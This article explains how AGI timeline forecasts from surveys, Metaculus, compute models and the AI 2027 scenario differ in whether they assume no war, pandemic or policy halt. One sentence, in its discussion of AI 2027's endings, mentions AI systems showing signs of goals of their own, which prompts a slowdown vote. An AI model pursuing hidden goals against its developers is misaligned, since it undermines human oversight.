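# Conditional and unconditional AGI forecasts, and the assumption of no catastrophe

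## What a forecast of AGI says and what it may assume

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence able to do nearly all cognitive work at or above human level. People in the field call estimates of when it will arrive "timelines". These matter to governments and companies because an organisation that expects AGI in 2028 faces different decisions from one that expects it in 2050. Published timelines lie decades apart. Much of that spread comes from disagreement about the technology, but some comes from what forecasters assume about the rest of the world, particularly about whether a war, pandemic, depression or government ban will delay the work.

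A forecast date for AGI also means little without a definition of the milestone. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the American research organisation RAND, define AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. The largest surveys of AI researchers use a stricter milestone, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which in the recent surveys means machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the 2023 survey, the median date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116, 69 years later, for the "full automation of labor", which Sarma and colleagues take to require economic deployment as well as capability.

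### How to read a distribution

A careful forecaster spreads 100% of the probability over all possible dates, including "never", and gives that whole spread as the forecast rather than a single year. On Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast world events, users answer date questions this way by dragging a slider to shape a curve over the range of dates.

In *When will the first general AI system be devised*, Barnett (2020) asked Metaculus users to forecast AGI, and about 1,900 forecasters have since responded. In early 2025, their combined forecast had a median of April 2030, with half the probability on each side of that date. A quarter of the probability lay before October 2026 (the lower quartile) and a quarter after April 2038 (the upper quartile). Many forecasters instead give an 80% interval, which leaves out 10% of the probability at each end. Someone whose 80% interval runs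 from 2028 to 2060 sees a 10% chance of AGI before 2028 and a 10% chance that it comes after 2060 or not at all.

The Metaculus curve was lopsided, with the lower quartile three and a half years before the median and the upper quartile eight years after it. AGI forecasts often have this shape because AGI cannot arrive earlier than today but could take decades. The most likely year, the mode, usually falls before the median in such a curve.

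Newspapers have confused the mode of a forecast with its median. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a detailed story of how superhuman AI might arrive. The year in the title was the team's mode, and their medians were somewhat later. When some of them published a new forecasting model months afterwards, several newspapers compared the old mode with the new medians and reported the difference as a change of mind. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) corrected this mistake. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030, so counting from 2027 would overstate the shift by about a year.

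The probability that AGI never arrives is easy to overlook. On Metaculus, it is included in the 1.7% that users placed beyond the end of 2199, along with the probability that AGI arrives after that date. It is easier to see in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a survey from April and May 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, and that costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. The institute asked its panel how likely it is that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, in which year that will happen.

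The median expert answered 80% to the first question and 2050 to the second, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting contests, answered 80% and 2047.

The 2050 median applies only within the 80%, so "experts expect AGI by 2050" is not an accurate summary. Multiplying the two answers gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and a 60% chance by 2065 (0.8 × 0.75), with the overall probability passing 50% around 2057. These figures are rough, since the median answers to the two questions may come from different people, but the overall median is certainly later than 2050. The remaining 20% includes no AGI at all, AGI after 2100, and AGI that most of the panel declines to recognise.

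### Where the forecasts come from

Most published forecasts of AGI come from expert surveys, forecasting platforms, mathematical models or written scenarios. Expert surveys collect many AI specialists' answers to the same questions at one time and report the median. On forecasting platforms, anyone can submit a forecast and revise it at any time. Metaculus, one such platform, publishes the median of its users' forecasts, with more weight on recent ones.

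Compute-centric models project growth in the computing power used to build AI, usually combined with progress in algorithms into one quantity called effective compute, and estimate when there will be enough of it to reach a given milestone. Trend models extend the trend in some other measured quantity. A forecast can use both methods, as *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) does. Lifland and colleagues estimate the effective compute needed to automate coding partly from how much AI already speeds up software engineers at AI companies. They work out how fast that speed-up is doubling and extend the trend to the level at which a company would rather lose its human engineers than its coding AI.

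Written scenarios, such as *AI 2027*, follow one path in detail. *AI 2027* describes its path as "one of many possible futures", and such a path has no probability attached until someone assigns one.

A forecaster's opinion can also differ from their model's output. An all-things-considered forecast is the forecaster's final view, after adjusting for what the model leaves out. According to the AI Futures Project, Eli Lifland's median for the automation of coding in January 2026 was about a year and a half later than his model's output. His median for AI that surpasses top experts at nearly everything was a year and a half earlier than the output, because the model omitted the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy.

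### Conditional and unconditional forecasts

A driver who says the airport is 40 minutes away if there is no traffic has made a conditional forecast. If the road is jammed, the forecast does not apply, so a longer trip does not prove the driver wrong. A passenger with a plane to catch needs to know how long the trip is likely to take today, allowing for the risk of a jam. To work that out from the driver's figure, the passenger also has to know how likely a jam is and how long the trip takes in one.

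A conditional AGI forecast is a probability or date that holds only if a stated condition is met. An unconditional forecast is for the actual world and accounts for every possible interruption. An interruption here is any war, pandemic, depression, supply shock or policy halt that stops or slows AI development. A policy halt is one that governments or AI companies choose, from a short pause to a ban. Forecasters who set such events aside make a no-catastrophe assumption, whether or not they state it, and they do not all mean the same thing by it.

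Some forecasts state their condition openly. Metaculus has a type of question that pairs a yes-or-no event with a date, and users draw one curve for the date assuming the event happens and another assuming it doesn't. More often the condition is in a footnote or the preamble to a survey, and people leave it out when they quote the number.

Simple figures show what is at stake. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance by some date if nothing interrupts the work. Suppose also that there is a 15% chance of an interruption before then, and that AGI would still have a 10% chance of arriving by the date if one occurred. The unconditional probability is the average of the two cases, each weighted by how likely it is:

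P(AGI by the date) = P(no interruption) × P(AGI by the date, given no interruption) + P(interruption) × P(AGI by the date, given an interruption)

= 0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.425 + 0.015 = 0.44, or 44%.

The six-point drop equals the chance of an interruption multiplied by how much an interruption lowers the chance of AGI by the date: 0.15 × (0.5 − 0.1). Both factors have to be large for the condition to matter much. If an interruption were mild and left AGI a 40% chance by the date, the unconditional forecast would be 48.5%. If it ruled out AGI by then, the forecast would be 42.5%. If the chance of an interruption were 40% and the other original numbers stayed the same, the forecast would fall to 34%.

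Six points can move a median by very different amounts. In the first example the conditional probability has to climb from 50% to about 57% before the unconditional one reaches 50%. A forecaster who is fairly sure that AGI is near might see the conditional probability rise by ten points a year, and then the median slips by some eight months. For a forecaster with a flat curve that rises by two points a year, it slips by three and a half years. (Both figures hold the other numbers fixed. In reality a longer wait leaves more time for an interruption, and also more time to recover from one.)

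### Where the medians stood in late 2026

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, has some of the shortest timelines. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will probably arrive during 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". SAR is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028. That puts the median for TED-AI around the end of 2027.

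Three months earlier Kokotajlo, the member with the shortest timelines, had given SAR an even chance of arriving before 2029. The biggest reason for the change was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues translate this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. The chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% in even the most aggressive of their August forecasts.

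Their simpler extrapolations now put SAR between July 2027 and mid-2028. When they keep only the runs of their main model that match the 1.7 figure, the median is February 2027. Statisticians also call this conditioning, but it conditions on existing evidence rather than on the assumption that certain future events won't happen. The evidence is uncertain, since METR would not have been surprised by an overall rate anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one.

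Other close observers changed their forecasts less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the probability of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and adds that timelines lengthen if companies or governments act to slow development. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to the inference from SAR to TED-AI. He points out that METR measured the automation of AI research, while people with long timelines usually expect the obstacle to lie elsewhere, such as in collecting data from fields outside AI. His objection doesn't affect the SAR date, but it weakens the case for TED-AI soon after it.

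In the first week of December 2026, the median answer to Barnett's question on Metaculus was 15 April 2030. It had been October 2033 in October 2025, so users had returned almost exactly to their view of early 2025. The milestone is a single system that can pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges try hard to tell it from a human. According to Longterm Wiki, it must also show robotic skills and score highly on two benchmarks, one of general knowledge and one of programming. The robotics requirement alone makes the date a poor match for TED-AI. Users list a war over Taiwan, strong American regulation and a collapse in AI funding among the factors that affect the answer, and the question is not conditional on avoiding any of them.

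| Forecast | Milestone | Central estimate | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | SAR | During 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus, December 2026 | One system that passes a set of tests | April 2030 | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026, experts | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050 | Agreement comes before 2100 |
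| 2023 survey of AI researchers, in Sarma and colleagues | HLMI | 2047 | No major disruption to science |

Unlike the Metaculus row, the first two rows and the last leave out some of what could go wrong. A panel of professional forecasters estimated how long one omitted factor, deliberate slowdowns, whether voluntary or mandated, might delay TED-AI. In *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, a post of 8 December 2026, Oscar added those delays to the AI Futures Project's dates, which made the medians seven to nine months later. The calculation treats a slowdown as equally likely whether AGI is close or far off, an assumption Oscar doubts. It also excludes wars, pandemics and depressions, which would add further delay.

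## What timeline models and scenarios assume

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), part of the supporting research for *AI 2027*, gives a numerical forecast of when the leading AI company will have a superhuman coder, a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. That is an earlier and narrower milestone than AGI. The same web page includes both a conditional forecast and one that is close to unconditional.

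### Two kinds of forecast on one page

The page opens with a chart of probability curves for the superhuman coder. According to the caption, the curves assume no large-scale catastrophe (such as a solar flare, a pandemic or a nuclear war), no slowdown by governments or the companies themselves, and no significant supply-chain disruption. An invasion of Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, would violate the supply-chain assumption, and a ban on large training runs would violate the assumption of no slowdown. The caption doesn't mention a depression or a collapse in AI funding, although a severe enough depression might count as a large-scale catastrophe.

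The table below the chart gives each forecaster's results. Its last row is an "all-things-considered" forecast, which Lifland and Jurkovic describe as combining their models with "other possible influences such as geopolitics and macroeconomics". This forecast therefore accounts for the possibility of a war or recession, while the charted model does not. Its medians are one to two years later than the charted model's, so anyone who quotes "the *AI 2027* forecast" needs to specify which one they mean.

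That gap doesn't measure how much delay the forecasters expected from wars and recessions. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the successor to this forecast, Lifland recalls choosing a later date than his model's because of "unknown unknowns", by which he meant limitations and mistakes in the model. The team later found one such mistake, a programming error that had made the model's median about nine months too early. Lifland and Jurkovic don't say how much of the adjustment came from geopolitics.

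The team circulated the conditional chart as its main figure. Lifland later explained that it was close to their overall views and that they had no time to draw a similar chart for the all-things-considered forecast. Max Harms then placed the chart beside curves from Metaculus and a similar site, Manifold, in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. He warned that a superhuman coder is not the same as AGI, but did not mention that the chart left out wars and bans, which users of the two sites had to allow for.

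### How the *AI 2027* models handle a slowdown

Lifland and Jurkovic used two models, and the simpler one shows why they needed the conditions. It starts from METR's measure of an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks the system can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a skilled human. In early 2025 a leading public system had a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% reliability, and they estimated that the horizon was doubling every four and a half months. Jurkovic guessed that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about 250 working hours, which is 1,000 times longer, or about ten doublings.

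At a constant pace, ten doublings take 45 months and end in late 2028. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, they take 29 months and end in August 2027. Both forecasters considered the two cases about equally likely. The model then adds time for making the system cheap and fast, and subtracts time because AI speeds up AI research.

The simulation never produces a run of months in which the horizon stops growing, which is how a war would have to appear in it. The trend does reflect some past disruption, because METR's data begin in 2019 and so cover the Covid pandemic. Lifland and Jurkovic also allow a 10% chance that the doublings slow down, each taking 10% longer than the last, but that slowdown is gradual, unlike the effect of a blockade that cuts off the supply of chips.

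The more complex model comes closer to representing an interruption. It estimates when AI systems will reach top scores on a test of AI research engineering, then adds the time needed to close the remaining gaps to real work. It assumes that the growth rate of computing power halves from 2029, because companies may struggle to pay for ever larger projects, and that human researchers' contribution also slows from about 2028. A funding crash might look similar for a while, but this slowdown happens on the same date in every simulated future that lasts long enough, so it does not measure how likely a crash is.

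The effect of such a slowdown also depends on the model. Lifland and Jurkovic attribute half of AI progress in 2024 to computing power and half to better algorithms, so halving the growth of compute would by itself cut the pace by a quarter. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a theory in which the same reduction halves the growth of time horizons, which requires algorithms to improve more slowly too when compute is scarce. The paper checks this theory on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. In both, the logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and at the same rate. This supports the direct link between compute and time horizon, but it doesn't test whether a chip shortage would slow algorithmic progress.

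The conditions are also less likely to hold the further ahead a forecast extends. After Lifland revised the complex model in May 2025, its median was 2030 but its 80% interval extended to 2095. The median is useful only if the world goes five years without a large pandemic, a nuclear war or a deliberate slowdown, and the far end of the interval only if it goes seventy.

### Biological anchors, Davidson's model and GATE

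Earlier models handle interruptions mainly through their choice of inputs. In her 2020 biological anchors report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Ajeya Cotra forecast transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution. Her model is compute-centric, meaning that it treats computing power as a key bottleneck to AI progress, as the research institute Epoch AI explains.

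Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods. Her reference points, according to Sarma and colleagues, were the computing power of the human brain, the computation in one human lifetime and the computation in all of natural selection. She then estimated when a developer could obtain that much. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* lists three trends she used for this step: hardware prices, willingness to spend and algorithmic efficiency. Her best-guess model gave about a 46% probability that the necessary compute would be attainable by 2050. Her overall median for transformative AI was 2050, which she moved to 2040 in August 2022.

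The 46% is the probability that developers could get the compute, not that they will use it. A ban on large training runs would leave the compute just as affordable, so it wouldn't change the model's estimate. The model could account for a war that destroyed chip factories through hardware prices, and for a depression through willingness to spend, but only if someone changed those trends by hand.

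Cotra wrote that she had not attempted to model "the possibility of exogenous events halting the normal progress of AI research", meaning events that come from outside the model. A reader later quoted this line to her while arguing that regulation could matter a great deal, and wondered whether her personal dates also assumed no coordinated slowdown. The question is fair, because a forecaster can leave wars out of a model and still allow for them in a personal median, and a reader can't tell from the median alone whether they did.

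The largest error in these forecasts so far has been to underestimate algorithmic progress, rather than to leave out interruptions. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, the blog of *AI 2027* co-writer Scott Alexander, compares the forecasts' inputs with later data. Both Cotra and Tom Davidson, who built on her work, came close on spending and hardware prices. But they expected algorithmic efficiency to improve by 30% a year, and it improved by about 200%. Over ten years, 30% annual growth multiplies efficiency by about 14, while 200% growth multiplies it by about 59,000. An underestimate that large makes a forecast far too late, which is the opposite of the effect of leaving out wars and bans.

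Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy estimates how long it will take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of tasks to AI that could readily do all of them. His best guess is that this requires 10,000 times more effective compute. He simulates the increase with a semi-endogenous growth model, in which progress gets steadily harder and research resources must keep growing to maintain its pace. The median result is three years.

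In a model like this, a funding crash would appear as lower investment, which would slow progress. Davidson simulates rising investment and the growing automation of research by AI, so he implicitly assumes no major interruption. His personal estimates, which include a 50% chance that the transition takes less than three years, are explicitly conditional on AGI arriving by 2100. That condition excludes futures in which a catastrophe prevents AGI for the rest of the century, but not those in which a war breaks out halfway through the transition.

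An assumption of no interruption is more likely to hold over three years than over the thirty between Cotra's report and her median, because there is less time for a war or a pandemic. Policy halts may be an exception, because governments that ignore AI today might act once it can do a fifth of all cognitive work, the point at which Davidson's three years begin. Davidson's model can also produce a date for AGI itself. The AI Futures Project reports that the model originally gave 2040 with his settings, and that newer data on compute and algorithms bring the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

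GATE, a model from Epoch AI, extends the calculation to the whole economy. Epoch AI describes its core as a loop in which investment pays for more computing power, which produces more capable AI, which automates more tasks, which raises economic output and frees up money for further investment. A user could easily represent a depression as a fall in output, which would then reduce later investment and automation. But nothing in the loop would start a depression, so the user would have to impose it from outside.

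According to the AI Futures Project, Epoch AI's GATE model predicts AGI in 2034 with its median parameters. Epoch AI does not intend the model's predictions as its own forecasts. The 2034 date follows from a set of assumptions, so it is not the same kind of estimate as someone's all-things-considered median, which reflects what they believe about the world.

### The AI Futures Model and its changing condition

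The AI Futures Model replaced the *AI 2027* forecast in December 2025. Its main coding milestone is the Automated Coder, a system that could replace a company's entire coding staff. The model represents slower growth in the inputs to AI progress in more detail than its predecessor did. The AI Futures Project sees a significant chance that this growth will soon slow as companies run into limits on chip production, investment, recruitment and energy. Slower projected growth in compute and staff accounts for about one year of the difference between the two models' dates for a superhuman coder. The industry reaches these limits by growing, and they would apply even in a peaceful world with no regulation.

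The model's announcement does not mention war, pandemics or a policy halt. Lifland and Kokotajlo explain in it how their all-things-considered views differ from the model's output. Lifland chose a later date because the model might contain mistakes and companies might run short of training data. Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the range in both directions. His reasons included doubts about METR's measurements, an intuition that the milestone was near and some private information. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved both forecasters' dates earlier after rapid progress in coding and also does not mention interruptions.

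In their Q2.5 update, Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they had been unclear about whether they were forecasting the actual world. Their supplementary documents implied that the forecasts were adjusted for non-technical slowdowns, but the group had given the question little thought, and "some of us were explicitly assuming the opposite". So no single condition applies to the group's forecasts from December 2025 until that update. Two members' medians could differ partly because one had allowed for government action and the other had not.

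Since then, the group has made its forecasts conditional on development going "as fast as is technically feasible". Lifland and colleagues consider this more informative than accounting for the likelihood of various levels of slowdown. There is a good argument for this, because an official deciding whether to slow AI down needs to know what happens otherwise, and a forecast that already includes a guess about the official's decision can't provide that. The conditional date is less useful for investors and school systems, which have to plan for whatever governments do.

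*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* accepts that a model may reasonably leave out shocks from outside, but asks forecasters to flag the omission clearly and, if the chance of such shocks is significant, to estimate it. The Q2.5 update flags the omission by stating a condition, but doesn't give the probability that the condition holds.

Taken literally, the condition that development goes as fast as is technically feasible rules out a pandemic that closes building sites for data centres. The Q2.5 update gives government intervention as its example, so the condition was probably written with policy in mind, but the update doesn't say what to assume about a war.

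The 2026 version of the model can represent one kind of interruption, a policy that reduces the compute available for AI development, if the user supplies it. Lifland and colleagues now simulate the leading company's training run explicitly, so they can estimate when AGI would arrive under such a policy. The model does not estimate how likely governments are to adopt one.

### Why a scenario leaves out shocks

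Timeline models leave out wars because they have no variable for them. Scenario writers can include any event they like, but *AI 2027* still reaches superintelligence without a major war, pandemic or depression. This is because of how its authors wrote it.

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote AI 2027 one period at a time, from the months up to mid-2025 through to an ending, then scrapped the draft and repeated the process. Harms describes the method as going step by step and imagining the most plausible next step. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from more than a year after publication, Lifland explains the weakness of choosing the most likely event each time. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, it probably won't happen in any given month, so a writer who always picks the most likely outcome will never include it.

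Choosing the likeliest event at each step works badly over a long enough story. If an extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening each month, the chance of getting through the 30 months from mid-2025 to the end of 2027 without one is 0.97^30, or 40%. A story with no such event would be wrong on that point 60% of the time, even though each step was the likeliest one.

Harms compares this to the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take by imagining that each stage goes to plan. His examples of what might go wrong include tariffs on AI chips, a terrorist attack, a war over Taiwan, the exposure of an important chief executive as a criminal, and harsh new laws. Some surprises, such as a hardware breakthrough, would speed AI up, but Harms argues that they can't bring AGI forward as much as strict regulation or the collapse of civilisation could delay it.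 If he is right, a scenario that leaves out both kinds of surprise will, on balance, show AI progressing too fast.

A writer can't easily fix this smoothness by adding a disaster. Suppose there is an 80% chance that one of eight obstacles will hold AI back, with a 10% chance for each. The story with no obstacle has a 20% chance, twice that of any story with a specific obstacle. It is therefore the best single guess, but it is still probably wrong. Harms accepts this, and says that adding a few strange events would make *AI 2027* more realistic in its strangeness but less likely in its details. He sees the smoothness as a reason to put the median date around 2030 or 2031, even though the most likely single story ends in 2027.

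One author replied that they should perhaps have signalled more strongly that their own medians were later than the story's timeline, but that the point was already in the first footnote and more caveats might have damaged their credibility with many readers. Lifland conceded more in the AXRP interview, saying that the team had tried to some extent to avoid a story in which too little goes wrong, but that "probably we didn't go enough in that direction". He suggested that they might have sampled more extraordinary events, deciding at random whether each one occurs, according to its probability. But he thought critics would seize on whichever unlikely event was drawn.

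In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggests thinking of AI 2027 as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that about four in five futures would go more slowly. That figure covers every cause of delay, including technical ones, so it gives no separate estimate for wars and policy halts.

One of the two endings of *AI 2027* includes a deliberate slowdown. A committee of officials and company leaders sees signs that the AI systems have goals of their own and votes to slow down, and the company uses its lead of a few months to move to a safer design. This is consistent with the timelines forecast's assumption of no slowdown, because the forecast covers only the time until AI automates coding, and the vote comes after that.

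The AI Futures Project has run a four-hour war game for 8 to 14 players more than 30 times, according to its *About Us* page, and about 25 such exercises informed the scenario. Cyberattacks occur in every game. In some, China invades Taiwan, and in a few the conflict escalates into a third world war. Most of the games still end with superintelligence. The games are weak evidence of how likely a war is, since players may take risks that governments would not.

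The games also begin late, in April 2027 of the scenario, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. The AI Futures Project starts there because it regards this as the last point in the scenario that is anywhere near a robust prediction, and because it expects governments to consider extreme moves only afterwards. Every game therefore assumes that nothing stops AI from reaching the coding milestone. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* disputes that order of events, arguing that if superintelligence arrives in the 2030s, as some of the *AI 2027* forecasters expected, there is a good chance that China will escalate over Taiwan before its leader starts paying serious attention to AI.

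The effect of a shock on a forecast also depends on when the shock happens. Harms originally assumed that trouble around Taiwan in August 2027 would slow AI development by September. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that a disruption to chip production takes time to have an effect, and Harms agreed. AI companies would still have the chips they had already installed. A blockade in late 2027 might barely affect a forecast for the end of that year, whereas one in 2025 would have had two years to slow development.

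## What expert surveys and forecasting platforms assume

Most large expert surveys are conditional, because their organisers told respondents to assume that nothing would seriously disrupt science. Readers tend to take them as forecasts for the actual world, since a person answering a survey, unlike a timeline model, can roughly account for the chance of a war.

### The instruction to assume no disruption

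Surveys have asked respondents to assume no catastrophe since at least 2011, when Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom surveyed 35 people at a conference on machine intelligence. Their question began "Assuming no global catastrophe halts progress", and the median estimate was a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2050. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a larger survey from 2012 and 2013, which asked respondents to "assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Later surveys reused this sentence almost unchanged.

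Müller and Bostrom wrote to about 550 people, including conference participants, members of the Greek AI association and the 100 most cited authors in the field, and 170 replied. They defined HLMI as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, a standard easier to meet than the one in later surveys. The median respondent gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075.

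Respondents could tick "never" instead of naming a year, and 16.5% did so for the 90% mark. Since the instruction told them to assume no wars or similar disruptions, a "never" should reflect doubt about the technology. Müller and Bostrom excluded these answers from the medians, so the 2075 figure describes only the people who named a year. Counting the "nevers" as very late dates would make it later. Their abstract gives the medians without mentioning the instruction.

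*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports its headline result without stating the condition that no major negative disruption occurs. The 2016 survey of 352 machine learning researchers found a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 45 years. This looks like an unconditional forecast in the main text, but two later sources show that the condition applied. For *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) resurveyed the 2016 respondents three years later and asked them to assume no major negative disruption, to stay consistent with the earlier phrasing. AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey series, also describes both the 2016 and 2022 estimates as conditional in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022). In the 2022 questionnaire (AI Impacts, 2022), the instruction appears directly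 above the HLMI question.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey, conducted in 2023. Of the 2,778 researchers who responded, 1,714 answered the HLMI question, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. This time the abstract includes the condition ("If science continues undisrupted"), but people who quote the date often drop it.

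| Survey and year of fieldwork | Milestone | Disruption | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | Assume none | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply | Assume none | 2061 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019, main sample | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median paid worker | No stated condition | 2060 |
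| Zhang and colleagues, 2019, earlier respondents | Every task, better and more cheaply | Assume none | 2076 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | Every task, better and more cheaply | Assume none | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply | Assume none | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Every occupation fully automatable | No stated condition | 2116 |

The main 2019 sample is the exception among the HLMI forecasts, because Zhang and colleagues describe the instruction to assume no catastrophe only for the 49 people they re-contacted, not for the 289 new respondents behind the 2060 date. If the condition made a large difference, the re-contacted group should have given earlier dates than the new one, but its date was 16 years later. This is weak evidence against a large effect, because the re-contacted group was small and its milestone was stricter.

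The statistical method also assumes that HLMI will eventually arrive. Both research teams fitted a smooth curve, the gamma distribution, to each respondent's three answers, and the probability on a gamma curve always approaches 100% over time. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some respondents may believe HLMI will never arrive, but the method can represent that belief only as a very late date.

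The HLMI median moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after moving by only one year in the previous six, so a figure from autumn 2023 is a poor guide to what researchers think today. A later wave was conducted in 2024. Katja Grace, the first author of the 2016 and 2023 papers, wrote in July 2025 that its results "should be out soon", in a reply to AlexChalk (2025), *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*.

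### Full automation and single tasks

In the 2023 survey, only the HLMI question included the instruction about disruption. Another 774 respondents estimated when every occupation would be fully automatable, and their question didn't mention disruption. Their date was 2116, compared with 2047 for HLMI. Grace and colleagues list expected disruption among the conceivable reasons for the gap, but because it is only one of them, 2116 is not necessarily the unconditional version of 2047.

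The respondents' own numbers suggest that disruption can't be the main reason the forecasts for HLMI and full automation differ. The HLMI forecast was 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047, and a straight line between those points gives about 30% by 2037. The forecast for full automation was only 10% by 2037. If disruption alone explained the difference, it would have to remove two thirds of the probability. Respondents would have to hold the extraordinarily bleak view that there was a two-in-three chance, within 14 years, of a disruption bad enough to rule out full automation until after 2037.

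Other differences between the questions look more important. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation likely to be among the last automated. Thinking about the hardest cases may have led them to give later dates. Some may also have pictured physical work, or employers adopting AI, even though the definition covered only whether automation was feasible.

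Respondents forecasting single tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, had to treat a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could build a system for it within a year, whether or not any lab would choose to. A company's voluntary pause therefore would not change these forecasts, but a war that destroyed the labs' data centres would, since the labs could no longer do the work.

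None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the no-disruption clause. To do that, researchers would have to ask two random halves of a sample the same question, with the clause for one half and without it for the other. Grace and colleagues split their sample this way to test a different feature of the wording. Half the respondents gave the probability of HLMI by fixed years, and the other half gave the years for fixed probabilities. The 50% date was 34 years away in the first format and 17 years away in the second. This change should make no logical difference, yet it doubled the forecast time to HLMI, so differences in wording between surveys could easily hide a modest effect of the no-disruption clause.

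### Panels and teams that forecast the actual world

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey that began with 339 experts. Its spring 2026 question about AGI doesn't require respondents to assume that no war or ban will interfere. A war that prevented AGI for the rest of the century would count towards the 20% chance that most of the panel won't agree before 2100 that AGI exists. A war that delayed AGI from 2045 to 2055 would make the forecast dates later. The median of 2050 is conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100, but it should therefore already include temporary delays.

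In a similar, earlier LEAP question, panelists forecast whether the panel would describe AI progress in 2030 as slow, moderate or rapid (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The average expert gave 28% to the slow scenario, in which AI stays close to its 2025 abilities. That 28% covers a stall caused by a chip blockade as well as a technical plateau. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) disputes what the figure measures, saying that respondents predicted the share of panelists who would choose each scenario and that the institute then reported those shares as probabilities.

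Forecasts in the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) also included the possibility of interruptions. Over four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts discussed long-range questions in teams (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). One question asked when a single AI system would pass a two-hour Turing test and three other tests. The median superforecaster's date was 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120.

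The teams' written arguments show that at least some members thought about interruptions. One forecaster put the chance of human extinction above 5%, and so gave "never" as the upper end of the interval. This is correct, because if more than 5% of the probability lies on "never", the 95th percentile can't be a date. Another team thought that if philosopher Nick Bostrom didn't affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, the most likely reason would be a non-AI catastrophe that set humanity back years or decades. Others mentioned legislation and deliberate slowdowns. War came up as a reason for both later and earlier dates, since it might halt the work or start an arms race that speeds it up.

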